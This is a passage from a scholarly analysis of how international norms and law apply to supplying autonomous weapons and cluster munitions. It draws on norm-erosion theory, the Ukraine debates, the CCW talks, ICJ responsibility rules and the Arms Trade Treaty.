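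The IFHV paper disputes her premise, arguing that states that never agreed with the prohibition enough to join it surely do not see themselves as acting against a norm. Frank Sauer, a security scholar interviewed alongside her, said Biden was weighing partners' concerns and the alliance's cohesion. That could explain his hesitation even if he did not believe in the ban. Still, a president who worries about his allies' disapproval is responding to their norm, whether or not he shares it.

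The idea of a last resort is a bigger problem, because any government that expects an invasion can describe its war as a fight for existence. The exception therefore covers the situations in which states most want the weapon. Sauer himself expected the transfer to hurt the United States later as another case of double standards.

### How scholars measure a norm's strength

Scholars often reach opposite conclusions about the same norm, which Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, attribute to differences in concepts and theories. Some scholars look at a norm's legal character and the institutions behind it, some at compliance and implementation, and some at concordance, roughly how widely states accept the norm. Many combine these. They also disagree about what makes norms stronger or weaker, citing factors such as coercion, stigma,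 precedent and legalisation. For example, scholars who gave most weight to American practice thought the ban on torture was dying, while Percy and Sandholtz, who distrust compliance as a measure, thought it was not.

Two of these measures barely work for autonomous targeting, because there is no treaty and nobody can measure compliance without an agreed standard. The remaining measures are what governments say and how they vote, and the UN votes make the norm look strong. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) recommends a wider measure that includes the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of both states and non-state actors. This would suit a rule that armed groups may break with weapons supplied by a sponsor.

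A norm can also be strong without being restrictive. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, defines strength as how far states share expectations about applying a rule in a certain way. She separates a rule's justification from the action that states draw from it, and calls a norm clarified when states widely agree on both. One of her examples is the right to self-defence after the September 2001 attacks, when states widely accepted the American view that it allowed force against states harbouring the attackers. The norm became clearer, but it allowed more force than a narrower reading would have.

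The same could happen to the norm of human control. Governments might settle their dispute by agreeing that an officer who marks out a search area exercises enough control. Every state could then endorse the norm and condemn violators, while drones selected which soldiers to kill inside that area. The norm would be stronger by Stimmer's definition, even though people who want a person to choose each target would have lost.

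### Telling the disputes apart while they are happening

The American torture memos discussed the treaty's definition of torture at length and concluded that the interrogation methods fell outside it, which presented the dispute as one about how the ban applied. Lesch and colleagues judge that this "only disguised" a challenge to the ban's validity, because the ban is absolute and the memos made exceptions to it. In their 2013 paper, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had been more lenient about this kind of argument. They suggested that an American breach might even strengthen the ban if Washington justified it as a valid exemption or if other states condemned it.

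This raises the suspicion that scholars label disputes by how they turned out. The torture case counts against this, since Lesch and colleagues coded the American position as partly a challenge to the ban's validity even though the ban survived. But the coding depends on whether a rule allows exceptions, which is often what the parties to a dispute disagree about. The cluster munitions treaty forbids its members to use the weapon "under any circumstances", so by the standard applied to torture, a last-resort exception would challenge the treaty's core. Rosert instead read the exception as a dispute over application that could help the norm. The United States and Ukraine had never accepted the treaty's absolute wording, so neither classification is plainly wrong.

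Lithuania is just as hard to classify. It abstained on UN resolutions supporting the cluster munitions and landmine treaties, but its *Explanation of Vote* (2025) reaffirmed its respect for the humanitarian aims of both. Urbonaitė (2026), in *Security over Stigma*, interprets its withdrawal from the landmine treaty as a coordinated regional response to Russia, not an isolated rejection of humanitarian norms. Under the coding for the ICC, however, a state that ranks another value above the norm is disputing the norm's validity. Lithuania's stated respect and its formal withdrawal support different conclusions, and observers may not know which matters more until they see whether other states follow.

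### Whether the argument needs a treaty

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann could classify disputes about the responsibility to protect, even though it is not a treaty, because states had agreed at the 2005 summit on a text naming the crimes it covered. That text contained a core claim with which they could compare later arguments. On autonomous weapons, states have agreed on one such claim, the 2019 guiding principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they have no agreed text on whether a machine may choose a person to kill.

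When Russia asks to let each state decide the form of human control, it disputes how a norm applies. Its objection to preventive prohibitions sounds like a dispute over whether a norm is valid, but Russia was rejecting a proposed ban, and a state cannot erode a ban that does not exist yet. Supplying drones that hunt people may make such a ban harder to agree on, but that is different from the damage this theory describes.

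Stimmer studies only well-established, binding law because she can be more confident that such rules carry real expectations. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that vague rules provoke more disputes over application than precise ones, and they blame the whaling ban's imprecision for disputes that later became challenges to the ban itself. Human control is a vaguer standard than the whaling ban was. Talks on it will run through 2028, and no body can rule on its meaning in the meantime. Disputes over its application could therefore become permanent, which is one of the conditions under which Zimmermann and colleagues no longer expect a norm to hold.

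Violators may offer little argument to study. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, conclude from six cases that states challenge a norm by not complying when no international negotiating system surrounds it. The CCW gives governments a place to argue about autonomous weapons in general, but it does not require them to justify a particular shipment. An army that fields drones able to choose their own human targets, and a supplier that ships them as ordinary equipment, may never offer a justification to classify.

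## The views that practice makes the rule and that self-defence comes first

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that what armed forces develop, test and use can determine how much human control seems acceptable, often before diplomats have agreed on anything. On this view, no settled rule exists yet, and a state that supplies autonomous weapons helps to create one. Many defenders of Ukraine's suppliers also deny that the suppliers are eroding a settled prohibition, but they do so because they think a state under attack may use any weapon the law of war permits, and its friends may supply those weapons.

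### How routine becomes a standard

Scholars usually trace norms to open argument. Campaigners persuade a few governments, those governments persuade others, and the result is often a treaty. Bode and Huelss, who study international relations, object that this account leaves out norms that grow out of routine. They also think scholars pay too much attention to what they call fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally right. Armed forces also follow procedural norms, such as reacting fast or obeying orders, which concern what works. Scholars tend to treat procedures as ways of carrying out fundamental norms. Bode and Huelss think procedures can also shape fundamental norms, because a method that officers adopt for its efficiency can come to seem right to the public too.

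Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of remotely piloted drones to kill suspected terrorists. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person controls them. Bode and Huelss think the strikes arguably broke the rules that protect civilians, but won acceptance because they looked precise and kept American troops out of danger. In a 2013 poll, 75 percent of American voters approved of the strikes. The practice did not create customary law, which requires consistent conduct by many states that believe the law requires or allows it. But it gave other governments a precedent to exploit, and Bode and Huelss expect that returning to the earlier standard will be difficult.

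Bode and Huelss expect pressure for autonomy to build in a similar way. A drone that waits for a person's approval reacts more slowly and needs a radio link that an enemy can disrupt. Once one army stops requiring approval and gains an advantage, others will feel pressure to follow. They acknowledge some resistance, since armies depend on control and the American military has cancelled several autonomous programmes after spending heavily on them.

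Air defence offers closer evidence, because parts of its targeting have been automated for decades. *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) reports, from detailed studies of these systems, that automation left crews with less to do but made the remaining work more complicated, and often gave them only a limited time to veto a target. Operators did not understand well enough how the system selected targets or what was happening around them, and they had little ability to question the machine. This level of control became normal through use, without any government announcing that it was enough.

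These studies show that crews lost control, but not that governments came to think the loss was right. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, the American military academy. Bode and Huelss could answer that what those states' armies do matters more than what their diplomats say. But they would then need a way to tell a norm from a habit. One sign of a norm would be that governments openly defend the practice when others challenge it.

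### What suppliers export along with a weapon

Because of exports, this argument also applies to armies that never designed an autonomous weapon. In the 2000s Israel developed the Harop, a drone that circles an area before diving onto a target, and India and Azerbaijan later operated it too. Bode and Huelss cite press reports that Azerbaijan used one to attack a bus in April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Even if a person picked out the bus, Azerbaijan had bought a weapon whose maker advertises that it can search for, identify and destroy targets autonomously.

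A buyer also takes on decisions that the supplier's engineers have made. Bode and colleagues give the example of target profiles, which may rest on weight, sound or radar signature. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but also covers objects that nobody meant to attack. Engineers also decide what the operator sees and how long he has to cancel an attack. A buyer that cannot inspect the software accepts these choices, perhaps without knowing about them, and trains its soldiers around them. Its army may then learn a looser standard of human control by using an imported drone, even if its diplomats vote for a strict one in Geneva.

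If practice makes the rule, a supplier that openly opposes any treaty spreads its standard just as effectively as one that quietly evades a rule. Exports could also spread restraint. If a major exporter sold only drones that could not attack a person without an operator's approval, its customers would build their training around that approval.

### Whether a treaty can still reverse practice

In 2018 Bode and Huelss thought that practice would shape ideas of acceptable conduct whether or not states agreed on a ban. In 2023 Bode and colleagues were more hopeful, arguing that a group of states could take the lead outside the CCW, drawing on earlier weapons bans, and that legal rules would be valuable even without China, Russia and the United States. After the November 2026 conference Løvold likewise concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Edwards (2026)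 reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots now counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, so such a treaty would have many potential members.

Cluster munitions show that a treaty can reverse an established practice among its members. Armies had used these weapons for decades before the 2008 ban, but Human Rights Watch (2023) knew of no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since states adopted it. Opinion among soldiers has changed less. A post on Völkerrechtsblog mentions a German officer who did not find the ban appropriate but said he would respect Germany's treaty commitments. So a treaty can change what armies do while many soldiers still think the weapon is useful, and that opinion may regain influence when war is near.

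Whether armies keep to a ban also depends on substitutes. The ethicist Zając, in *Cluster Munitions for Ukraine*, argues that armies give up a weapon only when they have another that does the job, and go back to it when the substitute runs out. For autonomous targeting, the most likely substitute is terminal guidance, which also copes with jamming. A treaty that clearly permitted terminal guidance would restrict armies less and would have a better chance of changing what they do. But it would not satisfy an army that wants one soldier to manage dozens of drones, or wants drones to search for targets where no pilot can see.

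Delay makes this harder. In den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that waiting could leave the talks "overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The mandate agreed in November gives armies two more years to get used to the weapons before states decide whether the rules will be binding.

### The argument from self-defence

The UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. Gholiagha and Sienknecht (2023) point out in *Between (ir)responsibility and (in)appropriateness* that it does not oblige other states to send weapons. They describe the arming of Ukraine as going beyond what the norm of self-defence requires, and think it has given rise to a new norm, a responsibility to support the victim. If so, a supplier may face both a norm to help and another to withhold a particular weapon.

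Frank Sauer resolved that conflict in Ukraine's favour in his July 2023 interview with Völkerrechtsblog. Data from the Vietnam War suggested that cluster munitions were about eight times as lethal as ordinary shells, and Ukraine had fewer guns and shells than Russia. Sauer blamed the West for part of this gap, because it had not sent Ukraine enough other weapons to do without cluster munitions. Like Ukraine and the United States, several members of NATO and the European Union, including Poland and Finland, had stayed outside the ban. Ukraine was fighting for survival, and the unexploded bomblets would be left on its own land. Sauer found its decision "very, very hard to argue with", although he wished that all states would renounce the weapons. Elvira Rosert expected the norm to survive and agreed with Sauer that the effect on it was a secondary concern in this case.

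Chatham House's *Supplying Ukraine with cluster bombs sends the wrong message to the world* (2023) answers that all parties must respect humanitarian law, whoever started the war. International law does separate the right to fight from the rules for fighting, so a victim of aggression is still bound by the law of war. This does not refute Sauer's argument, however, which concerned a weapon that Ukraine had never agreed to give up. No state has agreed to give up autonomous weapons either.

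Zając defends the American shipments on narrower grounds. The shells already existed and the United States planned to destroy them, so sending them required no new production. Ukraine would fire them on its own heavily mined land, where unexploded bomblets would endanger the same people its army was defending. Ordinary shells had nearly run out, and Russia threatened Ukraine's existence.

This defence applies poorly to autonomous drones. A supplier can copy targeting software without limit, so the exception would not end when old stock ran out. Commanders may take more care with civilians when they use the drones on their own territory, but that does not answer the moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill, since the people they choose are mostly enemy soldiers. Only the argument from the threat to Ukraine's existence applies equally well to autonomous drones.

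### The case for leaving the treaties

Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025) take the argument from self-defence further in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper for the British think tank Policy Exchange. They want Britain to leave the cluster munitions treaty and the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. In their view, Europeans accepted these bans in a safe period after the Cold War, giving up weapons that Russia kept and counting on American stocks if a major war came. They also argue that mines slow an attacker and force him into killing zones, that one cluster shell can do the work of several ordinary ones, and that Britain might have to command allied troops who use weapons it has banned. They want the decision soon because, under both treaties, a state that is at war when its six-month notice runs out stays a member until the war ends.

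In the foreword, Ben Wallace, a former British defence secretary, complains that the landmine treaty prevented Britain and others from helping Ukraine. He offers this as a reason to leave the treaty, but it is also evidence that a ban can restrict what its members supply, even to a friendly country under attack.

One advantage of open withdrawal over quiet evasion is that both treaties require a departing state to explain its reasons in full. Verdirame and colleagues would keep the restrictions on nuclear weapons, and argue that stronger conventional defences would make Europeans less likely to want nuclear weapons. But their main reasons for withdrawal, that a weapon works and that the enemy has not renounced it, apply to every effective weapon. By the same reasoning, a state that fears Russia should never accept a ban on autonomous targeting unless Russia does too.

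### Ukrainian arguments and the American position

Ukrainians have been having a similar debate about AI. Some people dismiss ethical questions about battlefield AI as a luxury of peacetime, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site with ties to the government. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the site that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also thinks human verification of targets is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster machine.

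Hoskins predicts what threatened states will do but does not show that they are permitted to do it. Ukraine's rules also count somewhat against his prediction. Its defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, although Ukraine has no wider policy on autonomous weapons. So a state fighting for survival has, at least on paper, kept a limit that no treaty imposes. Practice may be looser, since a Ukrainian engineer has described an earlier attack in which drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

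The United States bases its position more on law than on need. Its 2024 submission to the UN stated that humanitarian law already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations for autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute article, American delegates in Geneva repeatedly argue that the law already requires human judgement in telling soldiers from civilians and in weighing harm, that commanders remain accountable, and that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who observe none. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input than a drone attacking in a city. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

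American and Russian delegates forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also struck out wording that would have required autonomous systems to work predictably and reliably, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which draws on the same report. The United States can fairly say that reviewing every target would be unworkable in missile defence. But if the law already demands human judgement, the United States should have little reason to oppose a text that says so. The deletions suggest that it reads existing law as allowing some machines to attack without human review of each target.

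Flexible judgement may also weaken under pressure. The Lieber Institute article cites Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, and says that operators often spent only twenty seconds on each. A person approved those strikes, so this was not autonomous targeting as defined here, but the example supports Hoskins's doubts about verification. A supplier that accepts the American position has no reason to ask its customer for more than obedience to the law, and a customer could claim to obey the law while approving strikes this quickly.

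### What limits the exception

Other states can claim the same need. Russia invoked self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Zając concedes that most states at war believe, or plausibly pretend to believe, that their cause is exceptional, but he insists that people can recognise a genuine exception. He compares Ukraine to a family sheltering from a blizzard in a house that contains asbestos, which nobody would take as a reason to resume building with asbestos.

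The comparison leaves open who recognises a state as the victim. In Ukraine's case, other governments nearly settled this when 141 states voted in March 2022 to condemn Russia's aggression, but few wars produce that much agreement. Even then, a vote about who started a war does not determine which weapons the victim needs.

Zając also doubts that precedent matters much. He argues that if one violation can set off many others, the norm was too brittle to last anyway, and if it cannot, Ukraine's exception does little harm. He overlooks the likelier case, in which each exception makes the next slightly easier to defend. He saw little reason for any member to leave the cluster munitions treaty, but Lithuania's withdrawal shows that a member's reasons for joining can weaken when its neighbourhood becomes dangerous.

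An exception is easier to contain when it depends on facts that outsiders can check, such as where, against what, and until when a state uses a weapon, than when it depends on the state's own claim to be fighting for its existence.

### Supply with conditions

Conditional supply is a middle position in which the supplier sends the weapon only after the recipient has promised in writing how it will use it, as Ukraine did for American cluster shells. The promise should reduce harm. It is also meant to preserve the norm, because both governments are admitting that the weapon needs special justification.

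The supplier enforces the terms mainly by threatening to stop deliveries. Verdict (2023), a legal commentary site, reports that the United States suspended cluster munition sales to Israel in the 1980s, after Israel used them in Lebanon, and to Saudi Arabia in 2016, because of the harm to Yemeni civilians. Both suspensions came after the damage, and neither recipient was fighting off an invasion that threatened its existence. A supplier that believes its ally could lose the war would find the threat much harder to carry out, and the ally would know this.

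Autonomous weapons would need different terms. A supplier could ask the recipient to let drones select only vehicles and other military objects, to limit each search to a marked area and time, and to have a person approve any attack on people. But these promises are harder to check than those about cluster shells. Investigators can map where bomblets fell, but wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. The supplier would then depend on the drone's records, which the recipient controls. Building the limits into the software would work better than a promise, though a skilled recipient might rewrite the software.

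Recipients with enough power can refuse a supplier's conditions. The Lieber Institute article describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, over contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected the extra restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". A state that depends on a supplier for its survival is much less able to refuse, but its supplier also has less reason to insist. Conditions are most likely to hold when they match limits the recipient already set for itself. A supplier to Ukraine, for example, could write the defence ministry's own rule on human verification into the agreement.

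## What the law asks of a state that supplies weapons

A supplier's own soldiers do not fire the weapon, so a claim that the supplier broke the law has to rely on a rule about helping others. Some general rules cover every kind of weapon, but most of them apply only if the recipient acts unlawfully. Treaties on particular weapons go further and forbid members to supply the weapon at all or to help anyone use it. No treaty bans autonomous targeting, so the general rules are the main limits on a state that supplies autonomous weapons today.

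Whether a state may lawfully supply cluster munitions depends heavily on which treaties it has joined. Moczydłowski's 2024 law review note, *Tipping A Broken Scale*, argues that the United States could lawfully send them to Ukraine because the relevant treaties did not ban them and the Convention on Cluster Munitions had not become customary law, which also binds states that never signed. Trittenbach's *Military Support to Ukraine and Obligations to Attach Conditions* (2024) concludes that the Netherlands, which has joined the convention, may not help Ukraine use them. Both can be right because the two states have accepted different obligations.

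### Helping another state break the law

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on when states are responsible for breaches of international law. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, treated Article 16 as customary law. Under Article 16, a state that aids another in a wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The act must also be one that would be wrongful if the helper committed it.

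So the recipient must first have committed a wrongful act. Ukraine has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, so it does not break the treaty by firing the weapons. As Trittenbach points out, Dutch help with firing them would therefore not in itself engage Article 16. The problem is greater with autonomous targeting. If an ally's drones correctly identify and kill enemy soldiers, the ally has probably broken no rule now in force, even if no person chose the targets. There is then no wrongful act for which the supplier could share responsibility, however strongly it condemns autonomous targeting in Geneva.

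Lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must intend to help the wrongful act or only know about it. The article mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the aid must be given "with a view to facilitating" the act, which sounds like intent. If intent is required, a supplier that expects some abuses but only wants its ally to win would escape responsibility. A general suspicion that the ally might misbehave is not enough under either reading.

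The supplier must also have this knowledge when it gives the aid. A state that ships rifles has usually finished helping before anyone fires them, but a software supplier gives new help with each update it sends. If a supplier learns in March that its program mistakes farmers for fighters, and in April sends an update that extends the drones' range but leaves the fault uncorrected, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Suppliers often want battlefield data to improve their programs, and those data may also show them what the drones attacked.

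### When an armed group's acts count as a state's own

Article 16 covers help to states. When an armed group breaks the law, the usual way to hold a state responsible is to show that the group's conduct counts as the state's own, and the ICJ has made that difficult.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court held that the United States would be responsible for violations by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Financing, training and equipping the rebels was not enough, and on the evidence before the court, neither was participating in "the selection of its military or paramilitary targets". Writing target-recognition software involves a state less directly in an operation than choosing the targets does, so it would be very unlikely to meet the test by itself.

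A UN criminal tribunal proposed a looser standard for organised armed groups in the 1999 case of the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić. It required only overall control, meaning that the state helps organise or plan the group's military activity as well as paying and equipping it. The ICJ rejected this as a test of state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the genocide at Srebrenica. Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb army for years, but the court required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred, and found none. It also did not find Serbia complicit, because the evidence did not conclusively show that Serbia had supplied aid while clearly aware that the genocide was about to happen or under way.

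Both defendants still lost on other grounds. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, and had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by circulating a manual on guerrilla warfare. Serbia lost because it had breached its duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and it is greater for states with more influence over those involved. The court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention, but the law of war also includes the idea that a state with influence has a duty to use it.

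### The duty to ensure respect for the law of war

Under Article 1, common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The ICRC reads this duty as covering other countries' conduct as well as a state's own. In its view, a state must not send weapons when facts or past patterns lead it to expect that the recipient will use them to violate the conventions, and must also do what it reasonably can to stop violations by those it supports. The Netherlands accepted that the duty covers other countries' conduct in pleadings before the ICJ in February 2024, according to Trittenbach. The United States has rejected a reading this broad.

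In April 2024, the ICJ declined Nicaragua's request to order Germany to stop arming Israel. But it came close to endorsing a rule on supply by reminding all states of their obligations on arms transfers to parties to a conflict, which exist to avoid the risk that the arms might be used to violate the conventions.

A supplier meets this duty by making serious use of its influence, even if the ally ignores it. One way to do this is to make supplies conditional on lawful use, as the ICRC's commentary recommends. The duty suits arms supply better than Article 16 does, since an accuser need not prove that the supplier meant to help with a violation, or that the armed group acted under its control.

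Trittenbach extends the duty further than its wording easily allows. She argues that the Netherlands must ensure respect for all the humanitarian law that binds it, including the cluster munitions treaty, and should therefore press Ukraine to follow that treaty, which Ukraine has not joined. But it is hard to see how a state can fail to "respect" a rule that does not apply to it. Her argument has a firmer basis in Article 21(2) of the treaty, which requires each member to "make its best efforts to discourage" non-members from using the weapon. If only some states join a ban on autonomous targeting, the Geneva Conventions will probably not oblige members to restrain non-members, so the drafters would have to write that duty into the ban.

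### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, directly regulates the supply of conventional arms. More than 110 states have joined, including China and most European exporters. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

Under Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, a member may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or certain other war crimes. The article also forbids transfers that would break a member's obligations under other treaties, so it would cover a future treaty ban on supplying autonomous weapons for any member bound by that ban. For exports that Article 6 does not forbid, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms could be used for a serious violation of humanitarian or human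 rights law, consider ways to reduce the danger, and refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define that phrase, and some exporters take it to mean a risk that outweighs the benefits to peace and security.

Article 11 requires members to take measures against diversion, in which arms reach someone other than the intended recipient. An exporter can ask for assurances or refuse the sale. Trittenbach cites this practice as evidence that attaching conditions is normal in the arms trade, and therefore reasonable to ask of Ukraine.

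All three articles are hard to apply to software. The treaty covers eight categories of arms, including combat aircraft and missiles, and extends some of its rules to ammunition and to components sent in a form that allows someone to assemble the arms. Article 11 does not cover components, and the treaty does not mention software. Articles 6 and 7 would probably cover a large armed drone with a targeting program installed, but a program sent on its own appears to fall outside them.

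National rules can fill this gap. European Union members have agreed to refuse export licences where there is a clear risk that military technology might be used in serious violations of humanitarian law, and their common list of controlled items includes military software. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court applied such rules to parts, ordering the government to stop exporting F-35 components to Israel because of the risk of serious violations in Gaza. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the government, rather than the judges, had to assess that risk, and told it to reassess the licence. A court can therefore require a supplier to reassess its customer's conduct years after the first licence, although ministers may still make the final decision.

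### Clauses in weapons treaties

Treaties that ban a weapon avoid most of these difficulties, because members promise not to supply or assist even if the recipient is doing nothing unlawful. The CCW's protocols contain narrower promises.

| Treaty | Supplying the weapon | Helping with a banned activity | Operations with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Banned, to anyone | Banned, "in any way" | No special clause |
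| Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines (1997) | Banned, to anyone | Banned, "in any way" | No special clause |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Banned, to anyone | Banned | Allowed under Article 21, within limits |
| CCW protocol on mines (amended 1996) | Banned for prohibited mines, and for any mine if the recipient is not a state; restricted otherwise | No clause | No special clause |
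| CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Banned, to any state or non-state entity | No clause | No special clause |

The Ottawa and cluster munitions treaties allow limited transfers for purposes such as destroying the weapons. It is disputed whether letting a non-member move weapons across a member's territory counts as a transfer or as assistance, as the passage of American cluster munitions through Germany showed.

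An assistance clause covers help to "anyone", including states that have not joined the treaty. Trittenbach uses this to explain why Dutch support that helps Ukraine fire cluster munitions could violate the treaty even though Ukraine's firing them does not. The Netherlands would be breaching its own obligation, not sharing responsibility for a breach by Ukraine.

None of these treaties defines assistance. Scholarly commentaries on the mine and chemical treaties include blueprints, components and money, and Trittenbach adds equipment that launches the weapon, such as F-16 fighters dropping cluster bombs. On a loose reading, almost any military aid would qualify, because an army that receives shells can spend the money it saves on banned weapons. Trittenbach narrows the definition by requiring a causal link: the recipient must use the support to deploy the weapon, or the support must directly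 facilitate that use. This test is sensible, but it does not appear in the treaty's text and leaves open how much the supplier must know. The commentary on chemical weapons that she quotes refers to helping someone "resolved to engage in such prohibited activity", which would exclude a supplier whose customer decides to do so only later.

Countries that fight alongside the United States worried that ordinary cooperation would count as assistance. Some members of the Ottawa Treaty declared that merely taking part in joint operations does not count. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty allows members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use the weapon, but members may not use or transfer it themselves, or expressly request its use where they alone control the choice of munitions.

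Trittenbach holds that this exception does not cover arms supplies, because the Netherlands sends Ukraine equipment and money without running a joint operation with it. But Article 21 mentions cooperation separately from operations, so a supplier could argue that equipping an ally is military cooperation. She answers that the exception must not undo the core promise in Article 1. Her reading fits the treaty's purpose better, though the text gives some support to a government under pressure to help an ally.

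The CCW's protocols on blinding lasers and mines have no assistance clause, but both restrict transfers. The blinding laser protocol bans all transfers. Article 8 of the mines protocol forbids members to transfer any mine to a recipient other than a state or an authorised state agency, or to transfer anti-personnel mines to a state outside the protocol unless that state agrees to apply it. These rules are a precedent for the talks on autonomous weapons, which take place in the CCW under a mandate to elaborate an instrument. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have accepted both protocols, so they cannot object that a rule on transfers would be new to the CCW.

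### What the texts on autonomous weapons contain

The experts' draft of December 2025 had a transfer clause, as described earlier. The group's chair removed it from the revised draft circulated on 3 September 2026, one day before the group adopted its report, leaving no rule on supply. United Nations transcripts of the afternoon session show wider regret than the morning's objections suggested. Cuba's delegate said that the paragraph had majority support. New Zealand's thought that a less prescriptive wording was still possible, and Chile, the Philippines and Sri Lanka also raised the deletion. Germany, one of Ukraine's main suppliers, said for the record that manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer remained "an integral part of the future negotiations". India asked for language on diversion and noted that nobody had objected.

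Even the deleted clause would have changed little, because it covered only autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and few weapons are unlawful in every setting. A drone that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter might still be lawful to use over an empty desert or at sea, so its supplier could argue that the clause did not apply.

Other parts of the GGE on LAWS draft also do not cover supply. States should review a weapon's legality during its "study, development, acquisition, or adoption", which follows the wording of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and leaves out export. They must prevent violations by persons or on territory "under their jurisdiction". That could cover a software company at home, but not a foreign army that uses its product. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, stated that each state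 would conduct these reviews only in line with its own obligations.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is voluntary. The endorsing states promise to apply its measures, such as legal reviews, testing and a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, when "developing, deploying, or using" military AI. That wording does not include supplying it to others, so a government could follow the declaration fully in its own forces and still export systems to a customer that follows none of it.

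Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026), a legal scholar's paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a machine cannot supply the judgement reserved to operators. But for foreign sales, the directive only requires approval through "existing technology security and foreign disclosure requirements and processes", which mainly protect American technology and secrets. Other American laws limit the purposes for which recipients may use arms, require consent before they pass them on, and bar aid to units credibly accused of gross human rights abuses. None of them requires the customer to adopt the Pentagon's standard of human judgement.

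### One shipment of software, rule by rule

Suppose State A has voted for a treaty that would ban machines from choosing people as targets. A licenses target-recognition software to the army of State B, which is at war. B installs the software on small drones and gives some of them to an allied militia fighting on B's own territory. The militia marks out a valley, and the drones search it and attack anyone who seems to be carrying a rifle. They kill enemy fighters in one attack and farmers carrying long-handled tools in another. Both states have joined the Geneva Conventions and the Arms Trade Treaty.

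A's vote for a ban has no legal effect on its exports. If A later signed a treaty, it would have to avoid acts that defeat the treaty's purpose even before ratifying it, but it would be hard to prove that a single shipment did so.

The attack on the fighters was probably lawful, so Article 16 does not apply to it. The deaths of the farmers are not automatically a violation, because an attacker who took proper precautions does not break the law by making an honest mistake. An accuser would have to show that the militia launched drones whose effects it could not foresee or limit, or kept launching them after it knew about the errors.

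If the accuser succeeds, it must next show that B is responsible. The militia's conduct counts as B's if B had effective control of the attack or had made the militia part of its own armed forces. Otherwise, the accuser might argue that B itself did wrong by arming a group it expected to break the law. A is responsible under Article 16 only if it knowingly helped B commit the wrongful act. A probably knew too little at the first delivery, but the case against it would be much stronger if it kept sending updates after reports of the farmers' deaths.

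A does not control the militia under the ICJ's test merely because its engineers defined what a fighter looks like. That could change if A's staff ran the program on their own servers during the attack, directed the drones' search and could stop each mission, because A would then look more like a participant than a supplier.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover A? | What an accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
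| Article 16, aid to a wrongful act | In force as customary law | Possibly, for later updates | An unlawful attack or other wrong by B, and A's knowledge of it when it helped |
| ICJ control test | In force as customary law | Probably not | A's instructions for the attack, or its effective control of it |
| Duty to ensure respect | In force; its scope abroad is disputed | Yes, on the ICRC's reading | A could expect violations and did not make reasonable use of its influence |
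| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | In force for members | Not for software sent alone | A knew at authorisation that the arms would be used for the listed crimes |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | In force for members | Not for software sent alone | An overriding risk of serious violations |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 11 | In force for members | Not for software | A took no measures against diversion |
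| Transfer ban like the one on blinding lasers | Proposal | Only if the ban covers software | A delivered a banned item |
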